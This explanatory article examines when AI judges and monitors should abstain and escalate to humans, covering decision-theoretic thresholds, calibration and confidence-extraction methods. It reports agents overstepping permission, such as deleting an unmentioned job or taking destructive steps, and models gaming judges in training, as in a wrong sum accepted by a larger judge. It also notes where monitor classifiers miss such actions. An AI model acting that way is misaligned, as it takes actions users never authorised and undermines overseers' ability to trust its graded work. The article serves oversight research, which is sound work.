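# When AI Supervisors Should Abstain and Escalate to Humans

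## What does it mean for an AI supervisor to abstain or escalate?

An AI supervisor is a model that grades, labels, monitors or approves the outputs of another model, the supervised model. A supervisor that gives verdicts on outputs (this answer is correct, this reply is harmful, this command may run) is usually called a judge. A supervisor abstains when it declines to give a verdict on a case, and escalates when it passes the case to another decision-maker, normally a human. If it abstains without escalating, an answer may go ungraded or a training example may have no reward. If it escalates, someone else can decide the case, but this takes their time.

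People originally did most of the work of supervising AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, long the standard way to train chat assistants, developers train a reward model on human raters' comparisons of pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the assistant. Raters are slow and expensive, and on hard tasks they may know less than the model they are rating. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of raters who know less than the model. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In its experiment, people answered difficult exam and reading questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. A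 person worked on every question in that experiment, whereas with escalation the supervising model handles most cases alone and a person sees only the rest.

### Three jobs for an AI supervisor

The first job is grading outputs during training. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, but *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automated essay feedback, points out that no single yes-or-no rule captures the quality of open-ended work. A language model can grade such work instead. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model can either write the preference labels that developers use to train a reward model or supply the reward directly. Using a model is appealing because training produces so many outputs to grade. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models to refuse harmful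 requests, and each training run produced 76,800 responses to score.

The second job is scoring evaluations, where the judge measures a model and the score goes to researchers or buyers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives the usual motive, which is to spare physicians the reading, and adds that somebody must then validate the judge. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, checked its judge against three human annotators. The judge disagreed with their majority on only 4 of 200 responses, but the researchers had already revised its instructions over several rounds. The same model can also do both of the first two jobs. *Rubricon* (2026) used one verifier both to score training outputs on health questions and to grade the held-out test. Experts wrote the criteria for the test, but a blind spot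 in the verifier could still raise both the training reward and the test score.

The third job is watching agents at work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before running commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated classifier now makes that decision by default on most of the company's plans. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, however. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a careful engineer might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production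 systems.

The classifier hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because this rule counts only blocks, a doubtful action that the classifier allows goes ahead without anyone being notified. Escalation also requires a human with the relevant expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer needs knowledge of banking to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one.

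### One case, from output to verdict

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied a commercial judge called JEV that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no explanation. One of their cases asks whether some supplied evidence supports an answer. The answer is "President López"; the evidence names Antonio López de Santa Anna. The case goes through four steps:

1. JEV receives the question, the evidence, the answer and its instructions. The allowed labels are "supported" and "hallucinated".
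2. It gives "hallucinated" a probability of 0.81. The more probable label is the verdict, and its probability is the confidence, meaning the judge's estimate that its own verdict is correct.
3. The system compares the confidence with a threshold, the level below which it escalates. Li and colleagues used 0.9 in their main test. (How to choose that number is a question for the next section.)
4. Since 0.81 falls short, the case moves on. Had it reached 0.9, the verdict would have stood and nobody would have looked again.

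This design escalates to GPT-6, a stronger and far more expensive model that does not see JEV's verdict. GPT-6 called the answer supported, with a probability of 0.95. A human annotator who saw neither verdict judged the answer hallucinated, because the evidence does not show who carried out the act. JEV was right and suitably unsure, but escalation helps only if the recipient is better at judging the case than the sender, and here it would have replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

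A single case says little about how well such a system works. The table below has ten invented verdicts, with the threshold at 0.90.

| Case | Verdict | Confidence | The output was really |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.99 | good |
| 2 | fail | 0.97 | bad |
| 3 | pass | 0.96 | bad |
| 4 | pass | 0.95 | good |
| 5 | fail | 0.94 | bad |
| 6 | pass | 0.93 | good |
| 7 | fail | 0.92 | bad |
| 8 | pass | 0.91 | good |
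| 9 | pass | 0.74 | bad |
| 10 | fail | 0.58 | bad |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the supervisor gives a verdict. Eight of the ten cases reach the confidence threshold, so coverage is 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those eight. Only one of them, case 3, is wrong, so selective risk is 1/8, or 12.5%. Case 9 is also wrong, but it doesn't count because it goes to a human. Case 3 is a confident error, which is a wrong verdict with confidence too high to trigger escalation. It is also a confident miss, because the supervisor passed a bad output. If the supervisor had failed a good output with the same confidence, the error would be a false alarm.

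Raising the threshold to 0.97 leaves only two verdicts, both correct, so selective risk falls to zero. But coverage falls to 20%, and a human has to review the other eight cases, six of which the judge had got right.

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Over many verdicts given at 0.9 confidence, a calibrated judge is right nine times in ten. The eight accepted verdicts in the table have an average confidence of about 0.95 and seven are right, which suggests overconfidence, though eight verdicts are far too few to tell. A threshold only needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones, so it can work even when the judge is poorly calibrated. For example, a judge that gave 0.60 to all its right verdicts and 0.55 to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 would still separate them perfectly.

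JEV's confidence does this fairly well on public benchmarks. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 judgments, a coverage of 77%, and 94.7% of those judgments agreed with the benchmarks' labels. The selective risk was therefore 5.3%, or roughly 200 wrong verdicts that no one would have reviewed. Some of these are probably labeling errors in the benchmarks. When Li and colleagues had people re-examine 26 factual items that both JEV and GPT-6 had been marked wrong on, the people sided with the judges on 24. JEV was right on 67.7% of the 1,106 judgments below the threshold, so most of what it escalated did not need correcting.

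### Four reasons a judgment can fail

A threshold catches a failure only if the judge's confidence drops when the failure occurs. The cause of the failure affects how likely that is.

Sometimes the question has no settled answer. Li and colleagues had people rule on 183 benchmark items, most of which JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the official label. The final ruling was indecisive for 36 of the 183, in some cases because both responses were acceptable. The instructions told the judges to choose A or B and ruled out ties, so a judge had to name a winner even in those cases. A confidence threshold works here only if the judge splits its probability about evenly, which it may not do. Escalation also helps less, because a human cannot find an answer that does not exist. The most useful thing the human can do is record that there is no settled answer or rewrite the question. *Beyond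 "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish such questions from their own uncertainty by letting them reply "data uncertain" or "model uncertain" instead of answering.

In other cases, the supervisor lacks information that someone could supply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The supervising classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of the lookup, so it can't check where the job's identifier came from. The user could easily say which job they meant. For factual questions, the missing information may be on the web. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) first tries to decide alone. If it is unsure, it searches and judges again, and if it is still unsure,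 it abstains and flags the case for a human. Thresholds suit this kind of failure best because the judge is unsure about something specific that the recipient can find out.

A judge may also face an unfamiliar kind of case. The judge in *AgentAbstain* had to decide whether an agent had declined to act. Some agents refused the one problematic step and completed the safe ones, and at first the judge did not count this as declining. The researchers found the gap by reading its outputs, then added partial abstention to its instructions. A confidence threshold would have caught these cases only if the judge had been less confident about them than about ordinary ones, and there is reason to doubt that this holds in general. Li and colleagues had tested JEV mostly on short answers with evidence attached, then tried it on 200 free-text replies with no evidence to check against. It was right 53.5%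 of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet its average confidence was 0.91, and its confidence identified its errors no better than chance. The length of the text and the missing evidence may both have contributed, so the result does not isolate unfamiliarity, but it does show that a judge can move outside the cases it handles well without becoming less confident.

Finally, the supervisor can be wrong on an ordinary case with no sign of it. One benchmark problem asks how far a parachutist falls from rest before reaching 95% of terminal speed. With mass m = 80 and drag coefficient k = 0.27, the distance is

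h = −(m / 2k) · ln(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 345 metres.

One response picked 345 after a flawed derivation, and the other ended at 270. JEV wrongly preferred the second with a probability of 0.91, just over the threshold, so the verdict would have stood. The flawed derivation may not explain the error, because when Li and colleagues told JEV to put the final answer first, its accuracy on that benchmark rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%. By definition, a threshold misses errors made with confidence above it. Raising it slightly would catch this error but would also flag many correct verdicts. Such errors matter more when JEV judges whether a response is harmful, and Lee and colleagues found that it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses.

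### Relying on the judge to report its own limits

Abstention and escalation both rely on the supervisor to identify the cases it can't judge reliably. A human who reviews only escalated cases never sees the supervisor's confident errors, so can't estimate how many there are. To estimate that number, humans need to audit a sample of verdicts chosen regardless of the supervisor's confidence.

The supervised model can also gain from the supervisor's mistakes. In training, a bad response that the judge passes gets the same reward as a good one, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Many judges apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) says that once a rubric becomes the reward, its defects become the target of the model in training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) prints a fluent answer from a small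 model 57 steps into training against a larger judge. The answer gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31, and the judge accepted it. One example cannot show that training produced the mistake (a later section covers the experiments that measure this), but training would reinforce mistakes of this kind.

An agent could also try to persuade a monitor to approve a command, so Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what its classifier reads. The classifier still let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for a destructive step the user had never mentioned. The full system works in two stages, and the first is a quick filter instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, this filter missed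 only 6.6% of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% by overruling many of the first stage's blocks, including some correct ones. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix the misses but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

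## When should a supervisor hand a case to a human?

The right threshold for escalation depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and how much human time a review would take. If a wrong verdict does little harm, correcting it isn't worth a human's time. If it could let an agent wipe a production database, even a small doubt may justify a review. Chow (1957) worked out the basic rule for machines that read printed characters by assigning a penalty to each kind of error and to each refusal to classify a character, then deriving the system with the lowest expected penalty.

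### Chow's rule

Chow published the best-known form of the rule in a second paper in 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of d. Let p be the probability that the supervisor's best verdict is correct.

- Giving the verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p.
- Abstaining costs d.

Abstaining has the lower expected loss when 1 − p > d, so the supervisor should abstain when p is below 1 − d. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, this threshold is 0.8. The choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time also minimizes the total expected loss.

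The supervisor doesn't need an exact probability to follow this rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

When a supervisor chooses between two verdicts and its probabilities are accurate, the more likely verdict is right at least half the time. Escalating is therefore never worthwhile if a review costs more than half as much as an error, even if the reviewer is always right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated these costs for content moderation, using reviewers' time and wages for a review and the customers a business would lose for an undetected error. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by this estimate the supervisor should never escalate. But the estimated cost of an error includes only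 lost business. Including harm to people who see the content would raise that cost and make more reviews worthwhile.

Passing a bad output is often much worse than failing a good one, in which case each verdict needs its own threshold. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) calculates each threshold by dividing the penalty for abstaining by the penalty for getting that verdict wrong. Suppose the penalty is 100 for passing a bad output, 10 for failing a good one, and 5 for abstaining. The judge should pass an output only if the chance that it is bad is below 5/100, or 5%. It should fail an output only if the chance that it is good is below 5/10, or 50%. So a judge that is 90% sure an output is good should escalate, while one that is 60% sure an output is bad can fail it.

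### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can quantify how bad an error would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify the harm of either a mistake or a handover. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate.

This approach builds on *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces a verdict and one that decides whether to release it. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. At full coverage, the risk is the supervisor's overall error rate. At the other end of the curve, the risk is zero, but the supervisor may abstain too often to be useful.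 El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, some data make it impossible to guarantee zero errors without abstaining on everything.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for a developer to choose a point on the curve: cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. The first suits someone who needs labels of a known quality, and the second suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers.

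Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier on about 5,000 small photographs from ten classes. The first two columns below are their results, and the third is calculated from them.

| Coverage | Error rate on accepted images | Errors among images newly rejected at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 5.7% | – |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% | 9% |

The early abstentions are the most useful. Of the images the classifier abstained on as coverage fell from 97.8% to 89.7%, 40% were errors, but in the last step only 9% were. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that Chow showed in 1970 that these diminishing returns hold in general under the optimal rule. The threshold should rise until the error rate among the newly rejected cases falls to d, the harm of an abstention as a fraction of the harm of an error. If d is one fifth, this classifier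 should stop at a coverage of roughly 85%.

Raising the threshold can also increase selective risk. In the previous section's table of ten verdicts, moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 sends four more correct verdicts to a human but keeps the confident error, so selective risk doubles from 12.5% to 25%.

### Comparing the supervisor with the human

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, but the human who decides an escalated case can also be wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a rare type without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty. They proved that abstention with a fixed penalty is a special case of their method,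 in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

If we ignore the time and money that reviews take and treat all errors as equally bad, the best rule is to escalate when the human is at least as likely as the supervisor to be right on that case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this and gives a way to train a model to follow the rule, using past cases on which the human's decision is known. The human may be more likely to be right because they have information the supervisor lacks, as when a user knows which job they meant to cancel.

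Average accuracy is a poor guide to when a supervisor should hand a case to a human. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and an algorithm about 4%, so judging by averages alone, the algorithm should get every image. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but did far worse than its average on a small group. Part of the improvement came from having more doctors look at each image left to them, rather than from better matching of images to judges.

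Deferral also changes how developers should train the supervisor. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved that the best model for working alone is generally not the best one for sharing the work with a human. A model with limited capacity does better when its training focuses on the cases it will handle itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 100, whether the supervisor or the human reviewer gives it. Each review counts as a loss of 5, and the reviewer is wrong 4% of the time. Let e be the probability that the supervisor is wrong on a case.

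- Keeping the case costs 100e on average.
- Escalating it costs 5 + 100 × 0.04 = 9.

The supervisor should escalate when its chance of error, e, is above 9%, or equivalently when its confidence is below 91%. The cutoff would be 5% if the reviewer were perfect, so the supervisor keeps more cases once the reviewer's mistakes are taken into account. On a hard case where the human would err 30% of the time, a supervisor with a 25% chance of error should keep the case, because escalating has an expected cost of 35 and keeping it has an expected cost of 25.

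So far, the human can review every case that is worth reviewing. Now suppose the supervisor judges 1,000 outputs a day, with these chances of error:

| Supervisor's chance of error | Cases per day | Saving from each review |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 31 |
| 25% | 40 | 16 |
| 15% | 60 | 6 |
| 10% | 80 | 1 |
| 2% | 800 | −7 |

Without a limit, the human should review the first four groups, a total of 200 cases, which saves 1,700 a day. If the human has time for only 60 cases, the best choice is the first two groups, which still saves 1,260. This limit raises the cutoff from a 9% chance of error to between 15% and 25%, which means a confidence threshold between 75% and 85%. Okati and colleagues proved that, in general, the best policy under a cap on reviews is to escalate the cases where the supervisor's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most.

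A 61st review would save 6 more than it costs. Economists call the value of loosening a limit its shadow price. Here the shadow price is 6, so it is worth paying up to 6 extra for one more review. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labelling online shopping data, uses a shadow price to ration a slower, more expensive AI model, and separately tunes its threshold for human review to fit the review budget.

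With a fixed number of reviews, whether a case reaches a human also depends on how busy the day is. If the number of outputs doubles and the mix stays the same, the 40 worst cases leave only 20 of the 60 reviews for the 80 cases with a 25% chance of error. On a normal day, all the cases with that chance of error would reach a human. A supervisor that must decide as each case arrives can't rank the whole day's cases, so someone has to set the threshold from a forecast.

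The most uncertain cases are not always the best ones to review. If the human errs 30% of the time on the top group, each of those reviews saves only 5, and the second group should come first. What the human can do about an error matters too. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from a set of 720, half of them wrong. One queue ranked answers by risk alone, and the other also considered how easy and how important each error was to fix. Both queues caught nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors in the first queue, compared with 102 in the second. After corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained with the first queue and 72% with the second.

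Park and colleagues used no human reviewers, planted the errors themselves, and set the rules for which ones counted as correctable. Their second queue also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were harder to fix. That queue would help most where the human has to supply the right answer rather than just block a dangerous command.

### The incentive to guess

A supervisor may abstain too rarely because its training or testing rewarded guessing. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one. With a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

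p − c(1 − p).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with d equal to 1/(1 + c), because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + c less.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, because any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Most tests of language models work this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a decent answer containing a made-up fact. If two models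 know the same things and one guesses whenever it is unsure, the guesser will score higher. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who compete on these scores end up with models that guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same incentive in four leading benchmarks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to show how much of models' guessing it explains. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks but did not retrain a model under different scoring. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* does give an example of the pattern. On SimpleQA, a factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

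Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty and the confidence threshold in the question itself. If the threshold stays hidden, a cautious model wins under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty. Once the threshold is explicit, a single model can do best at all of them by adjusting when it answers. (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, the figure that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.)

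The same reasoning applies to judges. Developers will favour judges that never abstain if they select only for how often verdicts match human labels and count an abstention as a miss. Penalizing wrong verdicts in training can correct this, but the size of the penalty determines how confident a judge learns to be before it rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method, TruthRL, that sets the penalty at 1 and so teaches a threshold of 50%. The supervisor in the worked example should escalate below 91%, which requires a penalty of about 10. A judge trained with a penalty of 1 would have an incentive to rule on many cases that it should escalate.

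### What the rules assume

These calculations need a cost for each error, and one figure rarely fits every case. Suppose a review still costs 5 and the human still errs 4% of the time. If a mistake costs 1,000, as it might for a command that deletes data, the supervisor should escalate when the chance of error is above 4.5%. If a mistake costs 20, the cutoff is 29%. A single cutoff between these two would send the human too many trivial cases and too few dangerous ones.

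The supervisor's probabilities also have to be accurate, at least near the threshold. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right only 85% of the time. It will keep those cases at an average cost of 15 each, when escalating them would cost 9 each. A better scoring rule doesn't solve this, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, an incentive to abstain does not teach a model its true chance of success. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

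Finally, setting the cutoff requires knowing how often the human is wrong, ideally on each kind of case. If the reviewer in the example actually errs 10% of the time, perhaps because of fatigue, the cutoff should be 15% rather than 9%. Bachar and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the human as always right. Raghu and colleagues could estimate doctors' errors because several doctors had graded each image. Estimating the reviewer's errors is harder when a supervisor judges work that few people understand, because there may be no better judge to check the reviewer against.

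## Do AI judges know when they are likely to be wrong?

A language-model judge normally outputs only a verdict, so developers have to extract its confidence separately. Different methods for doing this can give widely different results on the same case. On public benchmarks, the better methods assign higher confidence to a right verdict than to a wrong one about 70 to 80% of the time. That makes escalation useful, but many wrong verdicts still get higher confidence than right ones.

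### Getting a confidence out of a judge

The method that needs the least computation uses the probability of the verdict token. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. Suppose a judge must reply "A" or "B" to indicate the better of two responses, and it gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.18. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives A a confidence of 0.80. This number is less informative if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because after several sentences in favour of A, the model is almost certain to write "A", even if the reasoning is bad.

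Developers often can't get token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

Developers can ask any judge model to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to its verdict, but many models choose from a few high, round numbers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Token probabilities can make the stated number finer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the middle of the range for each digit the model might write after "0.", such as 0.85 for the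 digit 8, and averages these values, weighted by each digit's probability. If the digit 8 has a probability of 0.6 and 9 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

Developers can also run the judge several times with some randomness and count how often it reaches the same verdict. If eight runs out of ten choose A, the confidence is 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. A later section covers ensembles of reward models, which apply the same idea to separately trained models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-agreement with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini. Self-agreement correlated better with being right (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence gave a better risk-coverage curve. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due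 to chance. On competition mathematics, both signals were weak.

Free-text replies rarely match word for word, so they need a different kind of counting. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. Suppose a developer asks a judge ten times what is wrong with a proof. Five replies blame one step, three blame another, and two find no flaw. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03,

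and it would be 0 if all ten replies agreed. When a judge outputs only A or B, the groups are just the two verdicts, so semantic entropy ranks cases in the same order as self-agreement. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried it on judges' sampled reasoning. It cost more than token probability or stated confidence and mostly did no better.

A probe estimates a judge's confidence from its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A developer runs the judge on cases with known answers, records the activations at each verdict, and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether the verdict is right. The classifier then scores new verdicts. This requires access to the model's internals, but it may recover information missing from the model's written output. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning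 models had internal signals that a question had no answer, but answered it anyway. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found separate internal signals for calibration and stated confidence, at right angles to each other, so one can change while the other stays the same. Judging other models' answers differs from answering questions, though, so a probe for judges needs its own test.

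Jung and colleagues proposed a method called Simulated Annotators. When several people label the same case and disagree, the case is probably hard, and the method imitates this with a single model:

1. Collect a few labelled comparisons from each of several people. Jung and colleagues used five comparisons from each of five people.
2. Put one person's comparisons into the judge's instructions as examples, ask for a verdict on the new case, and record the probability of each label.
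3. Repeat this with each of the other people's examples.
4. Average the probabilities. The label with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence.

If the five runs give A probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70.

Judges that compare two responses tend to favour a particular position, such as whichever response comes first, and this can produce high confidence that has nothing to do with quality. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, correct for it by asking for the verdict in both orders. Their method is called Bidirectional Preference Entropy. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers response A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it prefers A when A comes second. The method averages them and computes the entropy of the average:

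p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The uncertainty peaks at 0.69 when p̄ is one half. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first but only 0.25 when A comes second. The average is 0.60 and the uncertainty is 0.67, so a verdict that looked almost certain in one order is close to a coin toss. If the judge had given A 0.91 when A came second, the average would have been 0.93 and the uncertainty 0.25.

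### Measuring how good the confidence is

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a judge's confidence is from its accuracy. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gives the standard definition, which sorts cases into ranges of confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each range. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each range. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

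| Confidence range | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.08

On average, this judge's confidence is 8 percentage points away from its accuracy.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table of ten verdicts in the first section has eight right verdicts and two wrong ones, which make 16 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 9 of these pairs, so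 the AUROC is 0.56, barely better than guessing.

A judge can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC. If it is right 87% of the time and always reports 0.87, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to escalate. Llama-3.1-70B came close to this when Badshah and colleagues asked it to state its confidence on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses. Its ECE was only 0.059, but its AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

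Good calibration on average can also hide a kind of case on which the judge is usually wrong. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, all at 0.90 confidence, and 900 are right. Its ECE is zero. But 900 of the cases are short answers, and it gets 882 of them right, while the other 100 are long proofs, and it gets only 18 of them right. Its confidence is too low on the short answers and far too high on the proofs, and the two errors cancel out. If only verdicts below 0.90 confidence are escalated, none of the 82 wrong verdicts on proofs will reach a human. To find the problem, someone has to compute the calibration error separately for proofs, which means suspecting in advance that proofs are different.

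A judge can have a high AUROC even when its most confident verdicts are wrong. If a tenth of its wrong verdicts have higher confidence than every right verdict, and the rest have lower confidence than every right verdict, the AUROC is 0.90. But no confidence threshold can remove that tenth without also removing all the right verdicts.

### How well judges have done

Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, a leading judge at the time, on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chat responses. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the choice of most human annotators.

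| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated Annotators with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated Annotators with each person's real labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Simulated Annotators cut the expected calibration error by more than half. A control version showed the judge the same kind of examples but picked each "annotator's" preferred response by coin flip, and it achieved about 85% of that reduction. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the judge varied examples and averaging the results, and imitating real people's preferences added fairly little.

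Simulated Annotators did worse when Badshah and colleagues tried it on two smaller open models. Its AUROC was lower than that of plain token probability in all six comparisons (0.600 against 0.704 in one). This may be partly because their version measured confidence by the share of the five simulated annotators who agreed. With two possible verdicts, that share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which produces many ties.

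Their own method had a higher AUROC than token probability and stated confidence for all four judges on all three benchmarks, with values from 0.69 to 0.82. Much of the advantage went to the smaller models. For Qwen2.5-14B it raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 over token probability, but for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge, it never added as much as 0.01. Stated confidence was no better than guessing for any of the four. (Badshah and colleagues also use these scores to guarantee an error rate, which the next section explains.)

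All four of those judges date from 2024. Hsiao tested newer ones in September 2026, asking them whether a source document supports a claim. In the plain version of the instructions, the judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. A longer version added a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. The table gives the calibration error of the stated confidence, computed with an equal number of cases in each range:

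| Judge | Plain instructions | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The longer instructions helped every model, and the warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. But newer models were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4 had a larger calibration error than GPT-4o under both sets of instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger error than Sonnet 4, while Gemini improved. It is unclear whether the warning made the judges better at identifying their mistakes, because Hsiao did not report AUROC. Lowering every stated confidence by the same amount would improve an overconfident judge's calibration without changing how its verdicts rank by confidence.

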